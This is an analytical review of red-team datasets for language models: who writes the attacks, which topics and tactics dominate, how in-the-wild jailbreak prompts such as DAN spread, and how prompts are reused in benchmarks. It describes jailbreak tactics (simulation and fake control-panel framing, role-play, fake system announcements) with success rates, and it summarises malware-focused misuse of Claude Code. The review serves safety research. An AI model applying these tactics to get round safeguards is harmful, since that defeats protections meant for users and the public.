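The best argument for heavy contributors comes from the same competition. The researchers looked for what they call universal attacks, meaning wording that works on many targets with only small changes. They converted successful attacks to embeddings, linked any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios, which left five families. The largest contains 63 attacks that all present the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

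One person wrote every attack in that family. Of the five families that worked across the most scenarios, the next three also had one author each, all different people, and nine people contributed to the fifth, which covered the fewest scenarios. The discovery of templates that worked on many targets also affected the overall results. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at around the time entrants found these templates.

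The search method is somewhat biased towards single authors, because it groups attacks by wording and people tend to reuse their own wording. Two entrants who had the same idea but expressed it differently would probably end up in separate groups, and both groups might fall short of three scenarios. The result shows that one person can find a very general attack and apply it widely, but other people may have had the same idea.

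Some attacks also reveal far more than others. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the target. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus. Even many easy successes would have missed the weaknesses those 44 attacks exposed. The paper doesn't identify who wrote them, so they are more direct evidence for the value of rare attacks than for the value of prolific attackers.

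There is a good argument for letting enthusiasts continue when the aim is to find weaknesses. A limit of 100 attempts per person would have stopped the average member of the top 50 very early, and the organisers might have missed the simulation template. But this argument applies to only a small part of the data. The five families contain 117 attacks in total, equal to little more than 1% of the successes, whereas the top 50 entrants made about 239,000 attempts. Keeping most of those attempts needs another justification, particularly if a developer wants to train on them or use them to estimate how common a tactic is.

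Researchers could use Anthropic's contributor numbers to test directly whether prolific people make a dataset less varied. They could draw the same number of attacks from 50 prolific workers and from 50 less prolific ones, label both samples, and count the topics and tactics in each. Neither of Anthropic's papers reports such a comparison.

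## Which topics and tactics fill the datasets, and which are missing?

The attacks in Anthropic's dataset cover many topics unevenly, and the method of counting affects which topics seem most common. Ganguli and colleagues mapped every transcript and tagged a sample of 1,000 by topic.

The embeddings behind the map came from the 48th layer of the 52-billion-parameter prompted assistant. The UMAP algorithm reduced them to two dimensions while trying to keep similar transcripts close together. In a short memo on the same work, Ganguli and colleagues show the 26 labels they wrote on the map by hand. Seven are kinds of offensive language, such as racist language and profane jokes, although the instructions told workers to avoid obvious profanity. Other labels include theft, piracy, cheating, animal abuse and harmful health information. The label "offensive terms starting with given letter" matches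 the template attacks described earlier, so this shortcut was common enough to form its own cluster.

Another cluster contains 916 attempts to obtain personal data, about 2.4% of the dataset. The assistants sometimes invented details, such as an address that doesn't exist, but Anthropic could not easily check whether others, such as social security numbers, were real. It therefore used a search pattern to remove transcripts with anything resembling personal data before releasing the dataset. A successful attack is more likely to contain text like this than a failed one, so the public files probably understate how often these attacks worked.

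The tag study used 500 attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter assistant and 500 on the version trained with reinforcement learning. The five commonest of the 20 topic tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were rare. The tag "Other" was common, which Ganguli and colleagues take as a sign that any fixed list will probably be incomplete. The tags describe topics, so the study doesn't show how common each tactic was.

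Among the five most common topics, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. On the map, requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. These comparisons are shaky because people often disagreed about what counted as success. Agreement on a simple success-or-failure rating (Fleiss's kappa) rose only from 0.49 to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attacker's own rating and compared just the three reviewers.

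### What the workers didn't try

Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for a harmful program, even though their models had learned partly from Python code. They could have told workers that such attacks were possible, but they kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. They say it is unclear how to balance guidance with creative freedom, and that sharing the interface with more domain experts might have produced some of these attacks.

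The released dataset also contains no attacks that ask the assistant to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff had found in informal tests that this tactic could get the assistant trained with reinforcement learning to produce offensive content. Crowdworkers may not have needed it, since about 56% of the attacks targeted one of the three sizes of the prompted assistant, which was weakly defended. Only 7,871 attacks, or 20%, targeted any assistant trained with reinforcement learning, and workers couldn't tell when they were talking to one.

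When a topic such as self-harm is rare in a dataset, developers can give the few attacks about it extra weight in training. Weighting can't make up for a missing tactic, because the dataset has no examples of it.

### How instructions steer attackers

Anthropic asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and the first two adjectives describe rudeness more than danger. That wording may explain why hate speech, discrimination and bullying are among the most common tags, but Anthropic didn't report trying a different wording on a comparable group.

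The company also left "harmful" undefined, partly to encourage variety. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the preference data and sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters. Nine were recognisable harms, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and harmful pranks. They called the tenth "irrelevant" because it contained prompts that would not lead a model to say anything harmful, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. The data has no severity labels, so workers' questions about farts or alphabet soup count the same as their questions about violent crimes. The audit suggests that the vague instruction widened the range of attacks, but partly by adding trivial ones.

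Chehbouni and colleagues also found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team half of the data than in the helpfulness half, while the reverse was true of "old", "young" and "American". A model trained on the data could therefore learn to associate a group's name with attacks, even if few of the attacks were about that group.

To protect its workers, Anthropic told them to stay within their own risk tolerance and made no topic compulsory. Several of the rarest tags, such as child abuse and self-harm, cover topics that many people would rather avoid. This protection probably reduced coverage of those topics, though the paper doesn't test this.

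A lack of expertise can cause a less visible gap, where a topic is present in a dataset but its labels are unreliable. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. Someone who knows no chemistry may rate a useless recipe as a complete success. The researchers suggest asking specialist organisations to do this testing, or letting workers flag attacks that need an expert to evaluate.

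Attacks written by a language model give more controlled evidence on instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that they varied in 13 ways, including the length of the instructions and whether they defined harm. The researchers then had a language model rewrite five real sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's. Each of the 45 resulting versions named harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds, at one of three levels of detail. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, an automated method refined the attacks against five target models, and another model judged the replies.

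The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. Attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm in general, and 12.5% when they named a specific physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% with general instructions, 16.0% at the middle level of detail and 22.7% with the most specific instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7% without). These last two comparisons are weaker because they rest on only five original sets of instructions, which also differ in other ways.

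Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because they come from three kinds of harm and five models.

The researchers conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". That is plausible, but their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many topics they covered. It also provides little evidence about what people choose when the instructions leave the topic open. The researchers present the experiment as a reason to run human studies, not as a replacement for them.

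### When organisers choose the target

Dataset designers can assign each attack instead of leaving coverage to workers' preferences. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did this at Google DeepMind with 225 people, who produced 8,360 dialogues. Software generated each person's instructions by filling a template with random values. The instructions named a rule for the model to break, how adversarial to be, and a use case to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also named a demographic group to target. Participants chose the conversation topic themselves. They were paid for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

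The researchers compared the results with Anthropic's dataset and with data from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where entrants attacked eight models over three days in August 2023. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each set, along with some that users of a commercial system had flagged, and placed them on one map. An algorithm divided the map into 20 clusters, which reviewers labelled. The shares and effective numbers below are calculated from the published cluster counts.

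| Dataset | Three largest clusters | Their share | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords and security | 43% | 10.3 |
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% | 7.4 |

By this measure, STAR is the most concentrated of the three, though not by much. Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions did not give broader coverage than their structured ones, but these figures weakly suggest that they did. They also describe the map inconsistently, reporting "low clustering" for STAR in the main text but clustering similar to that of the other sets in the caption. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because different people produced the sets by attacking different models.

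STAR's advantage is that its instructions let the researchers direct attacks towards chosen topics and groups. They wanted attacks involving hate speech and stereotypes, and the gender and race bias cluster contains 1,013 STAR dialogues, compared with 140 from Anthropic and 45 from DEF CON. The attacks were also spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups named in the instructions, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants from those groups. Assigned instructions can therefore fill gaps that the organisers already know about, but they may not reveal others.

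The DEF CON clusters may also reflect what the organisers asked for. A cluster of dialogues about maths contains 359 from DEF CON but only seven from Anthropic and one from STAR. It seems unlikely that so many entrants chose maths independently, so the contest probably included a maths task. The maths cluster is therefore a reason to be cautious about Weidinger and colleagues' account, which describes the contest's instructions as more open-ended than their own and says its attacks gathered in areas that were not described as key targets.

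The topics in Anthropic's dataset rank differently on this map than in the tag study. On the map, help with malicious acts and crime together account for 36% of the dialogues, while the three clusters about racism, demographic hate, and gender and race bias account for 15%. In the tag study, discrimination and hate speech came first. The two methods divide up the topics differently, and the models' replies also affect the clusters, so which topic appears most common in a dataset depends partly on the method.

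The red-team sets again contain few code attacks. A cluster about software and image analysis includes 426 of the 3,165 user-flagged dialogues, but only 12 of the 11,626 dialogues from the three red-team sets.

### Topic balance across safety datasets

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of imbalance in ten earlier safety datasets for *SORRY-Bench*. They used GPT-4 to sort the requests by topic, then read the ones that didn't fit and revised the topic list until they agreed that its 44 topics were enough. Hacking into computer systems, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were over-represented, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal data were under-represented. There were less than a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud.

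Self-harm and animal abuse were also rare in Anthropic's tags. Researchers assembled the ten datasets for testing models, so the personal limits of Anthropic's crowdworkers can't fully explain why these topics are rare. Researchers may share the crowdworkers' reluctance, or they may think of fraud and hacking first.

Other gaps vary by dataset. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training safety classifiers, reports few examples about privacy or malware in its own data, but its classifier found many in another dataset, WildGuardMix. Combining these two datasets would presumably fill some of the gaps in each. Combining datasets does not fill a gap they share, as when both have little about self-harm.

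Xie and colleagues responded by building a balanced test with ten requests for each of the 44 topics. Earlier datasets had too few usable requests for many of the topics, so the researchers wrote new ones. Every harmful request in AdvBench, one of the ten datasets, is written as a command, so they also produced 20 variants of each of their own requests, including questions, misspellings, persuasive arguments and translations.

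A dataset balanced on one list of topics may be unbalanced on another. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted SORRY-Bench prompts into the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, aiming for ten unsafe prompts in each. Child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes, privacy, and abuse of code interpreters had only eight each. Equal counts are also a value judgment, since they give a request for legal advice the same weight as a request about self-harm. That may suit a test meant to cover every topic, but it doesn't reflect how common or dangerous each topic is.

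Datasets can also leave out groups of people in ways that a list of topics doesn't show. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets and found that these practitioners' ideas of risk tended to overlook the context of a conversation and the particular user. Drawing on earlier research, the paper adds that institutions in the Global North create most AI datasets and that most rely on English prompts. If a dataset has no prompts that reflect the experiences of migrants or young people, the harms specific to those groups may go unexamined, even if every topic has the same number of prompts.

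### Habit, or what worked?

A topic or tactic may be common because the organisers asked for it, because contributors thought of it easily, or because it worked on the target model. In Anthropic's dataset, the first two reasons seem to explain the topics better than the third. The company paid for completed conversations whether or not the attacks succeeded, and workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, so the dataset is largely a record of what people tried. Hate speech and offensive language was among the most common topics, even though some others had higher success rates. Workers may have learned from experience, but they couldn't adapt to a particular assistant because they didn't know which one they were talking to. A contest that pays only for successes gives entrants much more reason to repeat whatever works on the target.

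Tactics are easier to study when the organisers fix the goals. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The students worked on nine assigned tasks, such as eliciting gender bias or a hidden word, but chose their own tactics. Of their 1,364 dialogues, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the tactics by hand and grouped them into seven families. Most dialogues had several labels, so the rows below overlap.

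| Tactic family | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Misleading the model through earlier context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Disguising the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| No tactic | 110 | 6.4% |

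Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues. This broad family includes role-play, stories, games and claims that a request is for research. Role-play appeared 331 times in attacks that combined tactics.

How often students used a tactic didn't closely match how often it worked. Conflicting goals was the second most popular family of tactics but had a below-average success rate, and misleading context had the highest success rate of the seven families but appeared in only 198 dialogues. This suggests that students relied partly on tactics they already knew. The evidence is limited, though, because the gap of about two percentage points between misleading context and impersonation could be due to chance. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students got the model to break an arbitrary restriction 48% of the time, so any tactic they favoured for that task would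 look more effective overall.

The popularity of role-play may also reflect the date. Anthropic finished collecting its attacks in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released and role-play prompts became widely known. By 2025, students could draw on published examples, and 22 of their dialogues used versions of a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), seven of them successfully. Giarrusso and colleagues studied a different model and different people, so the contrast with Anthropic's dataset doesn't prove that publicity made role-play more popular. But it shows how quickly a dataset can become dated, since a tactic missing from Anthropic's dataset belonged to the most popular family of tactics in another dataset three years later.

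## How do collected attacks compare with those of ordinary users?

Most of the evidence on how ordinary users attack language models comes from two public chat logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors tried out and compared 25 models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar number from a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Neither project asked anyone to attack a model, so users made any attacks in these logs on their own initiative.

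*WILDTEAMING at Scale* counted 5,688 distinct tactics in prompts from the two logs and only 66 in a sample of Anthropic's data. Part of this gap reflects a real difference between what ordinary users and crowdworkers try, but much of it comes from how the researchers chose and labelled the prompts.

### From two chat logs to 5,688 tactics

The researchers selected conversations in which the user sent a single message and OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier, had flagged either the message or the reply as harmful. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept only the prompts for which a second classifier, Llama Guard, judged the new reply harmful. This step was meant to discard trivial requests that even a weakly defended model would refuse. The filtering left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

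GPT-4 then reduced each prompt to its plain request and labelled the tactics around it, starting from the researchers' list of 35 and adding new ones.

Suppose a user says he writes for television and politely asks for a rhyming scene in which a quiz contestant explains how she cheated. The plain request is for ways to cheat at a quiz. GPT-4 might list a fictional setting, a polite tone and an irrelevant style demand, which were all on the starting list, and a false professional pretext, which it had added. Its other additions included fake system announcements, claims that everyone affected had consented, and harm disguised as humour.

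The researchers merged the resulting 105,438 labels into 5,688 clusters, but the grouping is imprecise. One cluster includes direct requests for harmful content, which involve no tactic. Another, for role-play as a rule-breaking character, also includes threats to the model's existence.

The separate counts for each log imply that only 741 tactics appeared in both, unless pooling the prompts changed the clusters. Such a small overlap suggests that many tactics are rare, that many labels reflect chance differences in wording, or both.

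The researchers labelled attacks from other sources in the same way, including jailbreak prompts shared online (texts written to bypass a model's refusals) and attacks from PAIR, an automated method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another.

| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Labels per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts from the two chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
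| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| Safe-RLHF, a safety training set | 500 | 84 | 2.07 |
| Safety Llamas, a safety training set | 500 | 66 | 1.82 |
| Anthropic's data | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |

### How much of the gap is real?

Sample size explains only part of the gap between user prompts and Anthropic's data. New tactics appear less often as a sample grows, so a random 500 of the user prompts should contain at least a proportional share of the 5,688 tactics, or about 169. That is more than twice the 66 in Anthropic's data, and the 500 prompts would probably contain many more than 169.

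The number of labels matters too. GPT-4 attached about three and a half times as many labels to each user prompt, on average, as to each Anthropic prompt. The 500 Anthropic prompts received 884 labels, and the same reasoning guarantees only about 48 distinct tactics in a random 884 labels from the user prompts. The published totals therefore show that GPT-4 found more tactics in each user prompt, but not that users' tactics are more varied for the same number of labels.

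Length probably accounts for some of that. Zheng and colleagues report an average of about 19 tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt in Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team data, compared with about 70 in their own log. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 296 for WildChat. These averages include harmless messages as well as attacks, but longer texts generally contain more for GPT-4 to label. Anthropic's workers also spread each attack over about four exchanges. If GPT-4 was given only one message from each attack, it missed any tactic that took several messages to develop.

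The selection of prompts also favoured the users, because every user prompt had drawn a harmful reply from Tulu2-7B, whereas Anthropic's workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful. If tactics help attacks succeed, selecting successful prompts raises the number of tactics per prompt.

But weak models answer many harmful requests that use no tactic, so the filter let many of those through too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter on roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts. They had the model Mistral answer each one, ran the replies through OpenAI's moderation tool, and read the 1,200 prompts whose replies the tool flagged. Only 54 contained a jailbreak. Their definition was narrow and covered only templates reusable with any harmful request, so a story written around a single request didn't count. Even so, GPT-4's average of nearly seven tactics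 per WildChat prompt presumably includes a lot of ordinary storytelling detail.

GPT-4's instructions tended to have the same effect. They described every prompt as a jailbreak and asked for an exhaustive list of tactics, though they warned against inventing irrelevant ones. The starting list came from user prompts, so GPT-4 was better equipped to recognise users' habits than crowdworkers'.

The 666 jailbreak prompts that people shared online are a fairer match for Anthropic's 500 because the samples are similar in size and the shared prompts came from forums and websites instead of the filtered chat logs. The shared prompts yielded 510 distinct tactics. A random 500 of these prompts should contain at least 383 distinct tactics, nearly six times Anthropic's 66. A random 884 of their labels should cover at least 103 tactics, so this gap remains after both corrections, unlike the one for the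 chat logs.

The size of the gap is still uncertain, for two reasons. People post prompts they think are clever or effective, whereas Anthropic paid for any finished conversation. The starting list again wasn't neutral, because some of its examples quote DAN and Alphabreak, two jailbreak prompts that circulated widely online. But it seems fairly safe to say that shared jailbreak prompts contain more tactics, and more varied ones, than the crowdworkers' attacks.

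That is partly because of when these prompts were posted. By then, the people posting them had spent months trying to get around ChatGPT's refusals and could read each other's attempts.

### Many posters, few templates

A set of prompts can contain hundreds of tactics even if most of the prompts are variations on a few texts. The 666 prompts appear to come from an early version of the collection in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The finished collection has 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets.

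Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked pairs that were more than 50% similar and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups of prompts, which they call communities. About 91% of the 131 communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities came from two accounts, appeared on two sites or servers, and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sites or servers, and 208 days.

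One of the large communities consists of the original DAN prompt and its close variants. It first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, spread to other forums about a month later, and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had patched its models. Another, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Some of its users had asked others not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. Anyone building a dataset only from public pages would have found those prompts months late.

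Because the method groups prompts by wording, it shows that a few templates spread widely, but not how many tactics those templates contain.

The authorship figures look very different from Anthropic's. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts posted over periods of more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each, or about 250 in total (18% of the collection). The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days. If output was equal within each of three groups (the one-time posters, these 28 accounts and the rest), the effective number of contributors would be about 410, compared with 77 in the earlier example based on Anthropic's figures. Both numbers are upper limits. Accounts don't correspond exactly to people, since someone may have accounts on several platforms or post a prompt that somebody else wrote.

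Concentration in the forum data therefore seems to come more from many people adapting the same templates than from a few prolific writers. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online, and they counted how often the seven most prominent appeared. They estimated the number of users from IP addresses and counted an attack as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply.

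| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now (DAN) | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

At most 1,297 users, about 0.6% of everyone in the log, used these seven texts a total of 9,845 times. Paid crowdworkers who fill in templates and unpaid WildChat users who paste them in produce the same kind of repetition.

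DAN had the most users and by far the lowest success rate, so it was popular more because it was well known than because it worked. The success rates aren't strictly comparable, because the classifiers detect toxic language. A prompt that asks for explicit stories is more likely to trigger them than one that asks for help with tax evasion.

Attacks in the LMSYS log are also concentrated, in this case on one model. Users sent flagged messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, but in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Among the seven models for which Zheng and colleagues give figures, Vicuna-33B had 5% of the conversations but 26% of the attempted attacks. Nearly all the successful attacks on it involved sexual content.

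People looking for such content may have kept using a model that supplied it, or a few of them may have sent many prompts. The researchers suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical messages elsewhere in the log. Readers can't settle the question from the release because its records contain no user identifier.

### Who is in the logs?

The people in the two logs chose to use research sites, knew or could have known that others would read their chats, and had free access to models they might otherwise have had to pay for. These conditions affect who used the sites and what they did there, though they don't make the attacks artificial.

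LMSYS visitors came largely to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of 777,453 English conversations from the log, describes these conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Someone who opens with a provocative request to see which of two chatbots complies may have no use for the answer.

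WildChat has a different bias. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a newer and larger version of it with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users much more than its occasional ones. Simple fact lookups made up roughly half to three-fifths of Copilot tasks, depending on the month, but between a sixth and a third of WildChat tasks. The later part of WildChat also contains huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which look more like program output than conversation.

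Counting contributors is difficult in WildChat as well. The release identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, which can change mid-conversation and may be shared by whole offices. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks because they appeared in too many places or languages or had more than 161 conversations. Those addresses made up less than 0.2% of all addresses but supplied about 21% of the conversations. Some may have been single heavy users or scripts, which would make the log highly concentrated, but researchers can't tell from the addresses alone.

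### What classifiers recognise as an attack

A million conversations are too many to read, so researchers rely on classifiers to find the attacks, and the classifiers affect what the attacks appear to be about. In the LMSYS log, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, 62% for sexual content, 39% for harassment, 7% for hate and under 2% for self-harm. In WildChat, 89% of the user messages the tool flagged were sexual.

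Anthropic's crowdworkers concentrated on discrimination, hate speech and violence, so users of the chat logs seem to have wanted different things. The contrast is probably exaggerated, though, because the tool's scores covered only those four kinds of content and violence, and a politely worded request for help with fraud fits none of these categories. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* started from conversations the same tool had flagged, so its thousands of tactics come mostly from the kinds of conversation the tool can detect. "Roleplay as a sexual character" is one of the 35 tactics on its starting list.

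Classifiers also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool and another classifier, Detoxify, on user messages in WildChat. At least one flagged 10.5% of the messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic. A search that relies on either classifier alone will miss many attacks.

The problem is worse when a study defines attacks by toxicity. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six sources, including chat logs and two DEF CON contests. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier scored both the user and the model as toxic, and as a failed one if it scored only the user as toxic. About 5% of conversations qualified.

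The researchers then compared attacks with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as vocabulary, readability and how far a text could be compressed. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. The largest difference was in length. A message from a successful attack was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that users have reached a limit on how sophisticated their attacks can be.

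The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. This definition counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempted jailbreak but treats an elaborate, courteous pretext for getting bomb-making instructions as normal conversation, so it excludes many of the most sophisticated attacks. Shen and colleagues began with prompts that users had tagged as jailbreaks and found that these prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of other shared prompts.

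User tags are also an imperfect guide to which prompts are attacks. Piet and colleagues rechecked prompts tagged as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection. Of the 2,674 left after removing duplicates, they confirmed about 900, roughly a third, as reusable jailbreaks. They excluded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, mostly long stories meant to lead to explicit content. Most of these stories would still count as attacks under a broader definition, but they also rejected harmful requests with no tactic, harmless prompts and instructions meant for human readers.

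Chat logs are better evidence of ordinary use than of attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two standard sets of test attacks with 9,089 queries from the LMSYS log. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts averaged about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the user queries. Kaur points out that this shows only that the tests differ from ordinary traffic, as any good set of attacks should. A comparison with attacks by people who mean harm would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

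### Accounts banned for cyber misuse

AI companies do see such people, and some have begun to publish summaries. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. They summarised what each account did and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

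The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. The most common use was writing malware, at 560 accounts (67%). About 65% sought help with hiding code or files from detection, and 56% with collecting data from compromised computers. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. So activity is concentrated here too, although the median account used 16 techniques.

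The red-team datasets contain almost no requests for harmful programs, but the banned accounts show that some users do want them. These accounts can't show what share of all misuse involves code, because the study included only cyber cases. Models have also become far better at programming since 2022, when asking for malware might not have seemed worthwhile.

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of cyber offenders either. They include only those that Anthropic caught and that Guru and colleagues had enough detail to classify. People who disguised their requests well enough to escape notice are missing, and their attacks would be the most informative for anyone studying tactics. The study also classifies what people wanted Claude to do, not how they tried to get it to comply, so it can't show whether offenders use the role-play and invented scenarios common in the chat logs or simply ask.

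The setting also differed, since four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, whereas the chat logs and Anthropic's 2022 dataset record people typing messages and reading replies. Over the year, misuse shifted somewhat from breaking into systems towards working inside them. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that help with finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

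The most dangerous case in the study was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Its operators used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out one stage of an intrusion after another with little human input. A dataset of individual prompts could include every request in such a campaign and still not record how the requests fitted together.

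## What happens when the same prompts are reused in later datasets and benchmarks?

Anthropic finished collecting attacks in June 2022, but researchers still use the prompts its crowdworkers wrote, which have gone into training sets, safety classifiers and public tests of new models. Reusing them saves the cost of hiring new attackers, but it also brings the habits of the same few dozen prolific people into each new dataset, where the prompts usually appear under a different name.

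### Where Anthropic's prompts went

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a training set from Anthropic's transcripts and one other source. They kept only the first question of each conversation and had a small language model write several replies to it. More than 70 new crowdworkers then judged each question and reply together against 14 kinds of harm. The release has 333,963 labelled pairs, over eight times the number of Anthropic's transcripts. Because several people labelled each pair, only 99,734 pairs are distinct, and they contain 16,851 distinct prompts.

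Other datasets later reused the BeaverTails prompts. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of safety classifiers, notes that a related preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, includes them. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also describes using a language model, guided by human experts, to write prompts that were more diverse than those in BeaverTails but kept their basic characteristics.

Meta also built the dataset for its safety classifier, Llama Guard, from Anthropic's opening messages. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, kept only the first message of each conversation, had Meta's own models write new replies, and asked an in-house red team to label the results. The red team marked 7,228 of the 13,997 prompts (52%) as safe. Presumably many of Anthropic's workers opened with something innocent and turned to the harmful part later, which this method cuts off.

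Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in the data used to train Llama Guard, 58% fell under criminal planning (a catch-all for crimes that fit no other category) and 26% under violence and hate. Only 89, or 1.3%, concerned suicide or self-harm, which had also been rare in Anthropic's topic tags. The six unsafe categories have an effective number of about 2.4.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used 2,000 randomly chosen Anthropic red-team questions for refusal training. They had GPT-3.5 write safe replies and mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make the models substantially safer. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* counted 66 distinct tactics in this "Safety Llamas" set, the same number as in Anthropic's data.

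In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five existing benchmarks into a standard public suite and ran it on 24 models. One of the five, AnthropicRedTeam, uses prompts from the 2022 transcripts.

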